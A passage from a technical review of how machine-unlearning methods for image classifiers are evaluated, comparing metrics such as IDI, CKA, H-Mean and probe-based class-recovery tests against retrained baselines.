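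The critic also needs labelled images from the forget set. A company that has deleted someone's photographs must therefore compute the index on other images of the same class. The labels only distinguish forgotten classes from kept ones, so if 100 classes are removed, the index does not measure whether the encoder still tells those classes apart. It also does not measure damage to the kept classes. Jeon and colleagues warn against using the index alone.

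### Stability across trials and data ratios

Jeon and colleagues answer doubts about consistency by pointing to small standard deviations. Over five trials with ResNets, none of the eight methods in the results table had a standard deviation above 0.017 on CIFAR-10 or 0.042 on ImageNet. The index was much less stable on their vision transformers, with standard deviations of up to 0.290 on CIFAR-10 (for ℓ1-sparse unlearning) and 0.231 on ImageNet (for EU-10). When they substitute another reference model, the standard deviations change exactly as they would if the reference were a fixed number. These deviations therefore leave out the variation between retrained networks, which was large enough to matter for CKA. Nobody has published an interval for IDI like the one that *Erased, but Not Gone* gives for CKA.

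The index also needs only part of the data. On CIFAR-100, the ranking of six methods stayed stable whether the critic trained on 5, 20 or 99 kept images for each forgotten one. H(Y) falls from 0.451 to 0.056 across those ratios, so the raw estimates must shrink a great deal, but dividing by the original model's gap largely removes the effect.

Jeon and colleagues also compared IDI with membership inference attacks that use a network's internal activations. On CIFAR-100, one attack succeeded on 53.13% of the forget set for the original network and 52.87% for the retrained one, with standard deviations of 2.88 and 6.15 points, so it could not distinguish the two. IDI always separates them because it is defined as 1 for the original network and 0 for the retrained one. Comparing standard deviations is fairer, and IDI still does much better, with a standard deviation of at most 0.07 for every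 method in the comparison, against a gap of 1 between the two reference networks.

### Substitute references and small gaps

A company that could afford to retrain would not need to unlearn. Jeon and colleagues answer that any reasonable unlearned model can stand in for the retrained one, and they show that four different references rank the methods identically. This is a matter of arithmetic. If s is the substitute, the new score is

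IDIₛ(u) = (IDI(u) − IDI(s)) / (1 − IDI(s))

which shifts and stretches the scale but cannot change the order while IDI(s) is below 1. For instance, EU-10, which retrains the last ten layers from random weights, has an IDI of −0.349. With EU-10 as the reference, fine-tuning's 0.671 becomes (0.671 + 0.349) / 1.349 = 0.756, the published value.

Changing the reference network shifts the zero point, which evaluators use to decide when to stop unlearning. With the fast fine-tuned network as the reference on CIFAR-100, CF-10's score goes from 0.175 to −0.097, so a method that had left too much information now appears to have removed too much. An evaluator without a retrained model can therefore use the index to compare two methods, but can't tell whether either has forgotten enough.

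The IDI divides by the difference between the original and retrained models, so even a properly retrained model is a poor reference if it barely differs from the original. In the worked example, where the difference is 0.30, an error of 0.02 in the numerator changes the IDI by 0.07. If the difference were 0.03, the same error would change it by 0.67.

An untrained network helps show how large the gap is. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* recommends random weights as a second reference, alongside retraining, to separate what a network has retained about a class from visual structure already in the images. Jeon and colleagues measured an IDI of −1.281 for an untrained network on CIFAR-10 and −2.955 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the retrained network therefore had 56% of the information that the original gained over random weights. On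 CIFAR-100 it had 75%, so the IDI scale from 0 to 1 covers only the remaining quarter.

Pretraining probably narrows the gap further. In one experiment, *Erase at the Core* started both the original and the retrained Swin-Tiny from weights trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger dataset that includes ImageNet's classes. The "retrained" model had therefore probably trained on the forgotten classes. Seven of the ten methods had an absolute IDI above 1, and the highest was 6.132, for a network whose retain accuracy had fallen to 0.11%. Such values are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the gap, so anyone who publishes an IDI should also report the gap, which is its denominator.

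## How each metric responds to over-forgetting

A method over-forgets if it removes more information about the forgotten class than retraining would, or if it damages the features of the kept classes. Most unlearning metrics were designed to detect methods that forget too little, and several of them miss over-forgetting or score it as success.

### Accuracy misses excess removal

EU-10, which resets and retrains only the last ten layers of a network, is the clearest published case of over-forgetting. The table shows EU-10 on two networks, along with a fine-tuned vision transformer. All three results are from Jeon and colleagues, who removed one CIFAR-10 class each time.

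| Method and network | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Retrained model's test accuracy | IDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU-10, ResNet-18 | 0.00% | 99.50% | 93.61% | 95.64% | −0.349 |
| EU-10, ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 100.00% | 95.51% | 95.49% | 0.757 |
| Fine-tuning, vision transformer | 1.90% | 99.85% | 97.58% | 97.96% | −0.871 |

On the ResNet-18, EU-10 looks like a good method that slightly lowers test accuracy. Of the twelve methods, it also had the output probabilities closest to the retrained model's, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. Yet its features held less information about the class than the retrained model's did. The shortfall was about a third of the original model's excess over the retrained model. The reset layers trained for 14 passes over the data, against 300 for the retrained network, which may be why their features were less useful for a class they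 were never trained on.

Ten layers are a much smaller share of the ResNet-50, where EU-10 left three quarters of the surplus information in place. Forget accuracy was zero in both cases.

Fine-tuning the transformer on the retain set took 130 minutes, longer than the 91 minutes it took to train the retrained model. Both models started from weights pretrained on a large image collection, so the retrained model probably kept some knowledge of the class from pretraining, and the longer fine-tuning probably removed more of it. Pretraining may also have narrowed the gap that the index divides by, so −0.871 could reflect a small absolute difference.

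A negative IDI does not necessarily mean over-forgetting. SCRUB and CF-10 scored about −0.06 on the ResNet-18, which could be due to chance, since nobody has measured how much IDI varies between retrained models. EU-10's score of −0.349, with a standard deviation of 0.019 over five runs, is harder to attribute to chance.

Accuracy is better at detecting damage to the kept classes, though an average can hide damage confined to a few images. Suppose a network forgets trucks and now mislabels 60 of the 1,000 automobile test images, the ones most like trucks. Test accuracy over the nine kept classes falls by only 0.67 percentage points.

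*Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) proposes a measure for this case, OU@ε, which uses only images near the forgotten class. It compares the original and unlearned models' probabilities for these images, after removing the forgotten class and rescaling the rest to sum to one. A larger difference counts as more over-unlearning. These are the right images to test, but the reference is the original model, and retraining also changes the probabilities near the forgotten class. A retrained model would therefore probably score above zero, and its score is the target.

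### Why IDI can fall below zero

Unlike on forget accuracy, the retrained model scores well above the lowest possible value on IDI, because its features still partly separate the forgotten class from the others.

The IDI can fall much further below zero when too much is removed than it can rise above zero when too little is removed. In the earlier worked example, the retrained model's estimates for the three layers add up to 1.69, and the original model's total is 0.30 higher. An encoder that had lost all information about airplanes would have a total of zero, giving an IDI of −1.69 / 0.30 = −5.6. Each layer's estimate can be at most 0.693, so the three can total at most 2.08, and the highest possible IDI is (2.08 − 1.69) / 0.30 = 1.3.

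An IDI near zero doesn't rule out damage to the kept classes. When Jeon and colleagues used EU-10 to remove five ImageNet classes, the resulting model had an IDI of −0.051, almost a perfect match with retraining, but its test accuracy was 65.78%, ten points below the retrained model's. They warn that a low IDI may reflect a general loss of information, and give this result as an example.

### Low similarity to the original model

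CKA with the original model falls when a method forgets a class, but also when it badly damages the encoder. When *Erase at the Core* removed 100 random ImageNet classes, random labelling had the lowest CKA, 0.034. It would therefore rank first if lower CKA counted as better, even though its retain accuracy was only 9.56%.

The retrained model had a CKA of 0.862 with the original, while the model produced by random labelling had a CKA of 0.034. By the triangle inequality, the CKA between these two models can be at most 0.54, so random labelling could not have closely matched the retrained model on those images.

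CKA with a retrained model directly penalises the damage caused by over-forgetting, as it did for gradient ascent in Kim and colleagues' experiments and for UNSIR in *Erased, but Not Gone*. But a low score on the forget set can mean either that the encoder is badly damaged or that it has forgotten nothing. The retain-set score helps to separate the two cases, because the original model scores almost as high there as a retrained one.

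EC, the method that *Erase at the Core* proposes, is a less obvious case than random labelling because the resulting network works well. EC attaches a small auxiliary network after each of the first three stages of the ResNet-50 and uses the ordinary head after the fourth. At each stage, it trains with a classification loss on the kept classes and a contrastive loss that pulls forgotten images towards kept ones. Deeper stages get larger weights (0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0). The finished model does not include the auxiliary networks.

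The printed contrastive loss averages −zᵢ · zⱼ / τ over every pair of a forgotten image i and a kept image j, where z is a feature vector scaled to length one and τ is 0.07. A double average of dot products factorises, so the loss is simply

L = −(z̄_F · z̄_R) / τ

where z̄_F and z̄_R are the average vectors of the forgotten and kept images. The loss keeps falling as the forgotten images move towards the kept average, even after they pass the point where retraining would have left them. Only the classification loss pulls the other way, and it concerns the kept classes alone.

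EC brought forget accuracy to zero, and its test accuracy on the kept classes was 73.84%, compared with 77.62% for the retrained model. Its CKA with the original model was 0.387, far below the retrained model's 0.862, but its IDI was 0.051 in absolute value, very close to the retrained model's 0.

These two results can both be right, because IDI depends on how well a critic separates forgotten images from kept ones, while CKA on the forgotten images depends on how the 100 classes lie relative to one another. EC may have rearranged those classes far more than retraining does. If EC also lost some of the differences between them, that would be over-forgetting that IDI cannot detect.

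### A composite score that ranks retraining fifth

To rank the methods, *Erase at the Core* combines nine results into a harmonic mean called H-Mean. It first converts each result to a scale where 100 is best:

- Forget accuracy, on training and on test images, becomes 100 minus the accuracy.
- Retain accuracy, on training and on test images, stays as it is.
- The k-nearest-neighbour accuracies on three other datasets become 100 minus the absolute gap from the retrained model.
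- CKA with the original, multiplied by 100, becomes 100 minus CKA.
- IDI becomes 100 × (1 − |IDI|), with a minimum of 10.

The paper leaves the retrained model's H-Mean blank, but its table contains everything needed to work it out. Six of the nine scores are 100. The retain accuracies are 84.47 and 77.62, and the CKA score is 100 − 86.19 = 13.81. Therefore

H-Mean = 9 / (6/100 + 1/84.47 + 1/77.62 + 1/13.81) = 57.3

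EC (85.75), contrastive unlearning (70.68), SCRUB (66.31) and even SalUn (59.63) all score higher than the retrained model, although SalUn still classified 23% of the forget set correctly and only 40% of the retain set. The CKA term accounts for nearly all of this, because a harmonic mean depends heavily on its smallest input and the formula lowers the score for any similarity to the original model.

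The paper's three other comparisons have the same problem, though in those only EC beats the retrained model. EC scores 71.2 on CIFAR-100, where the retrained model would score 66.7. It scores 70.0 against 67.3 after removing the ImageNet classes most like a set of bird photographs, and 62.5 against 50.4 with a Swin-Tiny network. The paper also used H-Mean to choose every method's settings, which favours settings that move the features further than retraining would.

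*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) found a similar problem in models that process both images and text. If lower forget accuracy always counted as better, the models farthest from the retrained one would score best. In one of its tests, a membership attack distinguished the forget set more easily in the retrained model than in the original. If a lower attack score counted as better forgetting, the original model, which was trained on the forget set, would rank above the model retrained without it.

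### Is divergence from the original the aim?

*Erase at the Core* favours low CKA because many methods reach zero forget accuracy with features that barely differ from the original model's, and a new classifier trained on those features can often recover the class. Moving the features away from the original's throughout the network is meant to prevent this. Damage to the model also lowers CKA, so the paper leaves SalUn, random labelling and SCRUB out of part of its comparison.

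But the argument fails if the goal is to match retraining. The paper calls the retrained model the gold standard, which makes 0.86 the right CKA, and EC goes well past that value.

The argument is stronger if the goal is knowledge deletion, because it is then acceptable to rank a retrained model below a method that removes more. But the rest of H-Mean is then wrong, because it penalizes a method for a negative IDI, which is desirable for knowledge deletion, and for any k-nearest-neighbour result that differs from the retrained model's.

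CKA is also a poor measure of how much information a network has lost. SCRUB's features were less similar to the original model's than contrastive unlearning's were (CKA of 0.53 against 0.70), but its absolute IDI was higher (0.702 against 0.403). SCRUB probably kept more information about the forgotten classes even though it changed the features more, since Jeon and colleagues measured a positive IDI of 0.517 for it with five ImageNet classes removed. Anyone who wants a class to be unrecognisable should measure recognition with a probe. H-Mean mixes the two goals and is not a sound measure of either.

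### What absolute values hide

Taking the absolute value of IDI at least treats the retrained model as the target, so going past it doesn't improve a method's score. However, the absolute value doesn't show whether a method has forgotten too much or too little.

An ablation in *Erase at the Core*, which removes parts of EC one at a time, shows how the absolute value of IDI can hide over-forgetting. The absolute IDI was 0.205 without the classification loss at intermediate depths and 0.233 without the auxiliary networks. These scores are similar, but the two versions err in opposite directions. The paper gives the raw value for the version without auxiliary networks as −0.233 and calls this over-forgetting. It describes the other version as weaker forgetting, which implies a positive value.

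The version with an IDI of −0.233 had a CKA of 0.63 with the original, while the full method had 0.39. This version removed too much information by IDI but changed the features less by CKA, so a reader who used low CKA as a sign of over-forgetting would have wrongly picked the full method.

Large absolute values are even more ambiguous. When the forgotten classes were the bird-like ones, random labelling scored 1.659 and SalUn 1.590. The signed values could be positive, meaning the encoders separate the forgotten classes better than the original did, as random labelling has done in other experiments, or negative, meaning they separate them much worse. Both readings are plausible because both networks had damaged kept classes.

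SCAR's absolute IDI on Swin-Tiny was 6.132, and the actual value was almost certainly negative. A positive value that large would mean that SCAR's features held more information than the original model's, which is very unlikely because they gave only 1.95% accuracy on a dataset of 65 kinds of object, close to guessing. If the value was negative, the retrained model must have had at least 6.132 / 7.132, or 86%, of the original's information about the forgotten classes, since no encoder can hold less than zero information. The scale from 0 to 1 then covered at most the remaining 14%.

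The k-nearest-neighbour gaps have the same defect, but the paper also reports the accuracies needed to recover their signs. After the bird-like classes were removed, the retrained model's features gave 22.8% accuracy on bird species. Pseudo-labelling's features gave 37.2%, which is 14.4 points higher, so they had kept too much knowledge of birds. SalUn's gap was almost the same size, at 14.7 points, but its features gave only 8.1%, below the retrained model's accuracy.

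### A signed gap for each set

The remedy is to subtract the retrained model's value, keep the sign, and do this separately for the forget set and the retain set. For a metric m and a set of images S,

gap(S) = m(unlearned model, S) − m(retrained model, S)

The retrained model then scores zero on both sets by construction, and no method can score better. If there are several retrained models, their average can serve as the reference, and their interval shows which gaps are too small to matter. Scoring the two sets separately prevents a surplus on one from cancelling a loss on the other.

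Some papers already compare accuracy with that of a retrained model. *CoUn* reports each result as a gap from retraining. *UnAct* (2026) uses a score that is zero only when a model matches the retrained one on both the forget and the retain terms. It also plots the worst of five forgotten classes alongside the mean, because the mean can mask a poor result on one class.

When a whole class is removed, the retrained model's accuracy on it is already zero, so the forget-accuracy gap can never be negative and cannot reveal over-forgetting. When the network had to forget trucks, *CoUn* found only small gaps for every method, including plain fine-tuning, and concluded that forgetting a class is relatively easy. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues on the same dataset, however, fine-tuning a ResNet-18 left two thirds of the surplus information in the features.

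The next table shows the idea applied to the ImageNet results from *Erase at the Core*. The last column gives H-Mean recalculated with gaps from the retrained model instead of the raw CKA and retain accuracies.

| Model | Test retain accuracy, gap | CKA with original, gap | Absolute IDI | H-Mean, original formula | H-Mean, with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 57.3 | 100.0 |
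| Contrastive unlearning | −2.1 | −0.17 | 0.403 | 70.7 | 88.9 |
| EC | −3.8 | −0.48 | 0.051 | 85.8 | 88.1 |
| DUCK | −5.3 | +0.04 | 0.538 | 44.7 | 86.0 |
| SCRUB | −11.9 | −0.34 | 0.702 | 66.3 | 73.1 |
| SalUn | −41.7 | −0.77 | 0.421 | 59.6 | 54.3 |
| Random labelling | −68.6 | −0.83 | 0.508 | 28.7 | 41.3 |

Under the new composite, EC's 15-point lead over contrastive unlearning disappears, and DUCK moves from far behind to within three points of both. The separate columns are still more useful because they show that EC has by far the best IDI but has changed the features much more than retraining would, whereas DUCK has changed them by about the right amount but has an IDI far from zero.

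A CKA gap of zero only means that the *amount* of change is right. Two models that each have a CKA of 0.86 with the original can have a CKA as low as 0.49 with each other. In the bird-like test, EC's CKA with the original (0.779) almost matched the retrained model's (0.787). Yet EC's features gave 45.5% accuracy on bird species, double the retrained model's 22.8% and slightly above the original's 43.0%. EC had changed the features of the forgotten classes about as much as retraining did, but it kept all of the bird knowledge that this test measures. CKA with the retrained model should therefore be reported alongside the signed gap.

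Excluding collapsed networks before judging a metric also helps. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, some criteria were associated with distance from the retrained model only when collapsed models were included. Those criteria had mainly separated collapsed models from working ones, which accuracy on the retained data can do more easily.

### Signed gaps for class-distance indices

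Published distances show why a retrained network's value is needed for comparison. When *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* removed airplanes from a CIFAR-10 network, most kept classes moved further from the airplane centre, by 3.81 on average, which the paper describes as consistent with removal. In experiments by Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues, unlearning nearly always moved the forgotten class closer to its nearest kept class. Either movement could be right, too small or too large, depending on where retraining would have put the class.

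Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues used cosine distance to measure the spread within the forgotten class. The class was more dispersed than in the original model in nine of twelve combinations of network and dataset. Compared with retrained models, it was still too concentrated in six combinations and too dispersed in three. Only this comparison shows that some methods may have over-forgotten the class.

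Over-forgetting shows up only faintly in a plain distance-to-spread ratio, but more clearly in its logarithm. In the earlier invented example, the original model has a ratio of 10 and the retrained model has a ratio of 1. An unlearned model with a ratio of 0.5 gets a rescaled score of −0.06 from the plain ratios, which is easy to overlook, but −0.30 from their logarithms.

The silhouette runs from −1 to 1, so it can fall above or below the retrained network's value without any adjustment. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* reports a silhouette of about 0.6 to 0.7 for the forgotten class in the original and unlearned networks, and near zero after retraining. The gap of more than half a point between the unlearned and retrained networks is clear under-forgetting. If a method scattered airplanes tightly among the ship, bird and truck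 clusters, most airplanes would lie closer to another class than to other airplanes, and the silhouette would drop well below zero. But merging all the airplanes with the ships would give a value near zero, as retraining does, so a zero gap is weaker evidence than a large one.

An index averaged over all classes mixes excess removal with damage to the kept classes. In *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning*, the overall silhouette fell from 0.301 to 0.246, which the paper attributes mainly to the forgotten class, airplanes. With ten classes of equal size, a fall of 0.055 could mean either that the silhouette for airplanes dropped by 0.55 and nothing else changed, or that all ten classes, including the nine the network was supposed to keep intact, became slightly harder to separate. Computing the silhouette separately for airplanes and for the kept classes, in both the unlearned and the retrained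 network, would show which happened.

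## Whether the metrics predict that a class can be recovered

A recovery test measures how well an unlearned network can be made to recognise the forgotten class again. This is a useful check on CKA, IDI and class distances because people who want a class removed usually care whether someone else could restore it. Recovery tests differ in which parts of the network may change and how many labelled images of the class they need. A network retrained without the class can also learn it, so a high recovery rate does not by itself show that unlearning failed.

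### Training a new head on the old features

The head is the easiest part of a network to replace. Jeon and colleagues took ResNet-18 networks that had unlearned one CIFAR-10 class, froze each encoder and trained a new, randomly initialised head on it. They used 2% of the original training data, about 1,000 images from all ten classes, including roughly 100 of the forgotten class. With the retrained network's encoder, the new head correctly classified at most 41% of the forgotten class's test images. With the encoders from SalUn, random labelling and Bad-T, it correctly classified over 82%, although all three methods had reduced forget accuracy to 0.1% or less.

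IDI gives similar results. Bad-T, SalUn and random labelling scored between 0.83 and 1.01, while COLA scored 0.010 and its new head did about as badly as the retrained network's. Part of this agreement is by construction, because at the last encoder layer the critic used to compute IDI is also a linear classifier on frozen features. The comparison also covers only seven methods, on one dataset and one architecture.

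A linear probe usually trains on the full dataset instead of a small sample. Gao and colleagues used a linear probe and also assigned each image to the class with the nearest centre. Their results below give the percentage of the forgotten class's test images recovered from networks with one class removed.

| Model | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-10, nearest centre | CIFAR-100, probe | CIFAR-100, nearest centre |
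|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Retrained | 77.4 | 47.1 | 85.2 | 70.4 |
| Random labelling | 92.5 | 80.3 | 79.0 | 87.2 |
| SalUn | 92.6 | 93.7 | 77.8 | 85.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 89.7 | 89.6 | 73.8 | 73.2 |
| UNSIR | 85.3 | 62.7 | 73.6 | 71.0 |
| SCRUB | 74.8 | 55.3 | 72.4 | 72.4 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1 | 52.0 | 67.2 | 41.4 |
| Singular value decomposition | 61.8 | 34.5 | 67.0 | 64.8 |

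All seven methods left most of the class recoverable by the probe, so all seven fail if the goal is to delete knowledge. The assessment changes if the goal is to match retraining. On CIFAR-10, four methods left more of the class recoverable than retraining did, and three left less. On CIFAR-100, all seven left less.

On CIFAR-100, the probe unexpectedly scored higher on the forgotten class with the retrained baseline, which had never trained on that class (85.2%), than with the original network (75.0%). One likely reason is that the original network fitted its training images closely, so their features are more tightly clustered than those of new images, and a boundary drawn around them misses some of the new ones. The retrained network saw no images of the class in training, so its features should not have this mismatch. Its probe may also have assigned the forgotten class a large region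 of feature space at the expense of the kept classes, on which it scored 74.1%, compared with 76.0% for the network's own head.

Gao and colleagues also tracked random labelling as it removed the airplane class. Forget accuracy fell to nearly zero within the first few iterations, while probe accuracy stayed almost unchanged for the whole run. More of the same training would therefore probably not have lowered probe accuracy.

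As a remedy, Gao and colleagues propose tying the head's rows to the class centres during unlearning, but this had very uneven effects on the probe's results. On CIFAR-10, it cut UNSIR's figure from 85.3% to 31.2% while barely harming performance on the kept classes. Random labelling's figure fell only to 85.7%, and the figure for NegGrad+ rose slightly. They write that the tied versions consistently leave less for the probe to recover than retraining does, but in their table this holds for 19 of the 30 combinations of method, dataset and number of classes.

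### Stronger probes find the class in retrained networks too

In four studies, a linear classifier was trained on the features of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 that had been retrained without one class. The classifiers recovered between 41% and 92% of that class. The table compares each figure with the one for a method from the same study that trains on random labels.

| Study | Classifier | Retrained | Random-label method | Difference, points |
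|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | New head, 2% of the data | at most 41% | over 82% (SalUn) | over 41 |
| *Erased, but Not Gone* | Linear layer, ten passes at a low learning rate | 45.1% | 74.7% (Amnesiac) | 29.5 |
| Gao and colleagues | Linear probe, full data | 77.4% | 92.6% (SalUn) | 15.2 |
| *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* | Logistic regression | 91.8% | 98.0% (SalUn) | 6.2 |

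The studies use different networks, and some figures come from training images while others come from test images. Even so, the pattern is what we would expect if the retrained features hold most of what a classifier needs. A weak classifier finds the class only where it stands out, so it does better on the unlearned network. A stronger classifier also finds the class in the retrained network, so the difference shrinks.

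A recovery rate of 75% could be far above the retrained baseline or slightly below it, depending on the probe. Weak probes are better for telling methods apart, but the strongest available probe gives a better estimate of what a determined outsider could extract, even if it makes all the methods look alike.

### Five images and a nearest centre

Someone with only a few photographs of the forgotten class could average their features and look for other images whose features are close to that average. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* reports results for this test with five photographs, averaged over ten classes and three training seeds.

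| Model | CIFAR-10, nearest centre | CIFAR-100, nearest centre | CIFAR-100, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3% | 67.9% | – |
| SalUn | 93.2% | 25.5% | 92.5% |
| Random labels, early layers only | 92.1% | 59.0% | 92.2% |
| Retrained | 41.5% | 25.5% | 87.4% |
| Untrained | 25.5% | 22.4% | – |

On CIFAR-10, SalUn left the class almost as easy to find as it was in the original network, and far easier than after retraining. On CIFAR-100, SalUn and retraining are tied, but both score only about three points above an untrained network with random weights, so the nearest-centre test could barely detect a difference between them if there were one.

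The linear probe still recovered 92.5% of the class after SalUn and 87.4% after retraining. The version that updated only the early layers had nearly the same probe result as SalUn, but its nearest-centre recovery was more than twice as high. Updating the last layers evidently moved or spread the class enough that a centre computed from five images recovered much less of it, but did not make the class any harder to separate with a flat boundary.

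The same caution applies to class-distance indices, because they depend on the same centres. An unlearned network can match a retrained one on such an index even though a probe recovers the forgotten class more easily from it. According to the study, updates that erase nothing could pass an audit based on geometric scores. The probe results fit this description, although retraining lowered probe recovery by only about five points more than unlearning did.

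The number of images probably matters too. Gao and colleagues computed each centre from all the images in a class and recovered 70.4% from their retrained CIFAR-100 networks, nearly three times the figure here.

### One linear map back to the original features

Jung and colleagues test whether unlearning has only distorted the features reversibly. They pass a small set of calibration images, none from the forget set, through both the unlearned and the original network. They then fit a single linear map from the unlearned network's features to the original network's, and apply it to the features of the forgotten images. If unlearning had only rotated and stretched the feature space, inverting that distortion would restore the original features.

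The map restored most of the forget accuracy within seconds across 14 methods on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Jung and colleagues put the remaining shortfall from the original model at "a few percent" in one place and 5–15% in another, but by either figure, the calibration images were enough to undo most of the change.

The test requires the original network, which an outsider would normally not have, and anyone who has it doesn't need to recover the class. The test is therefore better understood as a diagnosis of what unlearning did to the features. Like a probe, it also needs to be compared with the result for a network retrained without the class. That network's features still have much in common with the original ones, so a map fitted from them would presumably restore part of the class too.

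Jung and colleagues' own method, One-Point Contraction, was the only one they tested that resisted recovery by the linear map. If every forgotten image has features close to zero, a linear map sends them all to nearly the same point, so they cannot be told apart. They put thorough forgetting ahead of resemblance to retraining, so this result supports their method only as a way to delete knowledge.

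### Relearning from five images

*Erased, but Not Gone* fine-tunes the network, including the encoder, on five images of the forgotten class and counts the passes needed to reach 90% accuracy on that class's test images.

| Model | Runs that relearned the class | Passes needed | Kept-class test accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
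| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

The class was recovered fastest after SCRUB, but this is not evidence that the network had kept anything about the class. Its kept-class accuracy was 0%, so it no longer classified any image from the other classes correctly. A network that answered "airplane" to every image would also score 0% on the kept classes, and 100% on airplanes. *Erased, but Not Gone* uses this result to argue that recovery speed needs to be read together with kept-class accuracy.

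The same bias probably helped the retrained networks, which had lost around half of their kept-class accuracy by the time they reached 90%. The results for SSD and POUR-D are more convincing because these networks relearned the class in fewer passes than any retrained network and still classified more than three quarters of the other images correctly. These two advantages are not independent, since fewer passes also leave less time for damage. The study also ran each method only three times.

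The Amnesiac model did not relearn the class within the allotted fine-tuning, but a linear probe recovered 74.7% of it. A tester who used only fine-tuning would have concluded that the class was hard to recover.

### Recovery without any images

All these tests use labelled images, so the tester may be teaching the network the class afresh instead of uncovering what it had kept. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, try to avoid this with an audit that uses real images only to measure the result. The auditor has only the unlearned network and knows which class is missing. The audit generates artificial feature vectors, labels them with the help of the network's own head, and adjusts the head while keeping the encoder fixed.

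Their retrained networks also regained the class. When each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes was removed in turn, accuracy on the removed class rose from zero to between 12.2% and 54.1%, averaging 32.7%. On ten CIFAR-100 classes, the range was 26% to 80%. None of these networks had ever trained on the class they appeared to recover, so the test remains ambiguous even without the images.

Dehghani and colleagues handle this with a score and a matched baseline. Let R_f be the gain in forget accuracy and R_r be one minus any loss in retain accuracy, both on test images. The relearning score is their harmonic mean:

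RS = 2 R_r R_f / (R_r + R_f)

If a retrained network regains 54.1% of a class and loses about three points on the others, R_f is 0.541, R_r is 0.97 and RS is 0.69. Without a baseline, this score would look like serious under-forgetting. The second quantity, ΔRS, therefore subtracts the score of a network retrained without the same class. Only a positive ΔRS suggests that unlearning left more of the class behind than retraining did.

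The main table gives the highest ΔRS among ten classes, which exaggerates small differences. The highest of ten noisy differences would probably be positive even for a second retrained network. Fine-tuning, for example, has a ΔRS of 0.18 on CIFAR-10, but it regained 32.0% of the class on average, slightly less than retraining. SCRUB's 0.12 and NegGrad+'s 0.11 could also be noise, but Bad-T's 0.77 is too large to dismiss as noise.

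Dehghani and colleagues also ran a test from Ha and colleagues that uses five real images to rebuild the forgotten class's row in the head. On TinyImageNet, all ten unlearning methods regained at least 37% of the class on average with five real images, while retrained networks regained 4.2%. Without images, retrained networks regained 39.4%, and only random labelling and Bad-T exceeded that. Whether a method leaves more of the class than retraining does can therefore depend on whether the person trying to recover it has real images.

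Pretraining raises the baseline further. *Suppression or Deletion*, published in 2026, strengthens class-specific features inside a network while it is running, instead of training a new head. This restored the class after most unlearning methods, and also after retraining from a pretrained checkpoint. Removing the class from the later training data does not remove what the checkpoint had already learned. A company that fine-tunes a public model could therefore exclude the class from all of its own training data and still have a network that recognises the class when those features are strengthened.

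### IDI as a predictor of recovery

The next table compares the IDI values of Jeon and colleagues with recovery rates that two other groups measured on their own networks. This is a stricter check than a comparison within one study. All the results are for ResNet-18 and one CIFAR-10 class at a time.

| Model | IDI, Jeon and colleagues | Linear probe, Gao and colleagues | Relearning without images, Dehghani and colleagues |
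|---|---|---|---|
| Bad-T | 1.014 | – | 96.2% |
| SalUn | 0.936 | 92.6% | 80.9% |
| Random labelling | 0.830 | 92.5% | 71.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.671 | 89.7% | 32.0% |
| Retrained | 0 | 77.4% | 32.7% |
| SCRUB | −0.056 | 74.8% | 33.2% |

A rank correlation is 1 if two measures rank the methods in the same order, −1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Excluding the retrained model, the rank correlation between IDI and the probe is 1 across four methods, and the one between IDI and relearning without images is 0.9 across five. These figures are rough because there are so few methods, but the groups chose their settings independently, which should have weakened any agreement.

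IDI predicts recovery well at high values and less reliably at lower ones. Methods with an IDI above 0.8 left the class much easier to recover than retraining did. Fine-tuning has an IDI of 0.671, which indicates surplus information about the class, as does the probe. Yet relearning without images recovered slightly less of the class after fine-tuning than after retraining. The groups' settings may differ enough to explain this mismatch. Until someone measures IDI and runs both the probe and the relearning test on the same networks, an IDI of about 0.7 or lower is weak evidence that a class will be easier to recover than after retraining.

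### SCRUB, near retraining by IDI and far from it by CKA

On CIFAR-10, SCRUB has an IDI close to zero, which suggests that it matches retraining. But *Erased, but Not Gone* reports that SCRUB's CKA with retrained networks on airplane images is lower than the original network's.

The disagreement appears even within a single study, so different implementations probably don't fully explain it, although SCRUB is sensitive to its settings. In that study, a probe on the SCRUB network with the poor CKA recovered about as many airplanes as a probe on a retrained network. SCRUB was also close to retraining in the other groups' results, within three points on the probe that Gao and colleagues used and within one point when Dehghani and colleagues relearned the class without images.

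Recovering the airplane class depends on whether the network separates airplanes from ships and trucks, which CKA on airplane images alone does not measure. SCRUB seems to have rearranged the airplane representations differently from how retraining does, but made them about as hard to distinguish from other classes.

This good result is specific to CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, relearning without images recovered an average of 75.0% of the class after SCRUB, compared with 46.7% after retraining.

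The other methods in *Erased, but Not Gone* give CKA no more credit as a predictor of recovery.

| Model | Forget-set CKA with retrained networks | Airplanes recovered by a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.800 | 45.1% |
| POUR-D | 0.630 | 70.2% |
| POUR-P | 0.627 | 83.4% |
| SSD | 0.603 | 70.2% |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 46.0% |
| Boundary Shrink | 0.443 | 49.4% |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 74.7% |
| UNSIR | 0.017 | 54.2% |

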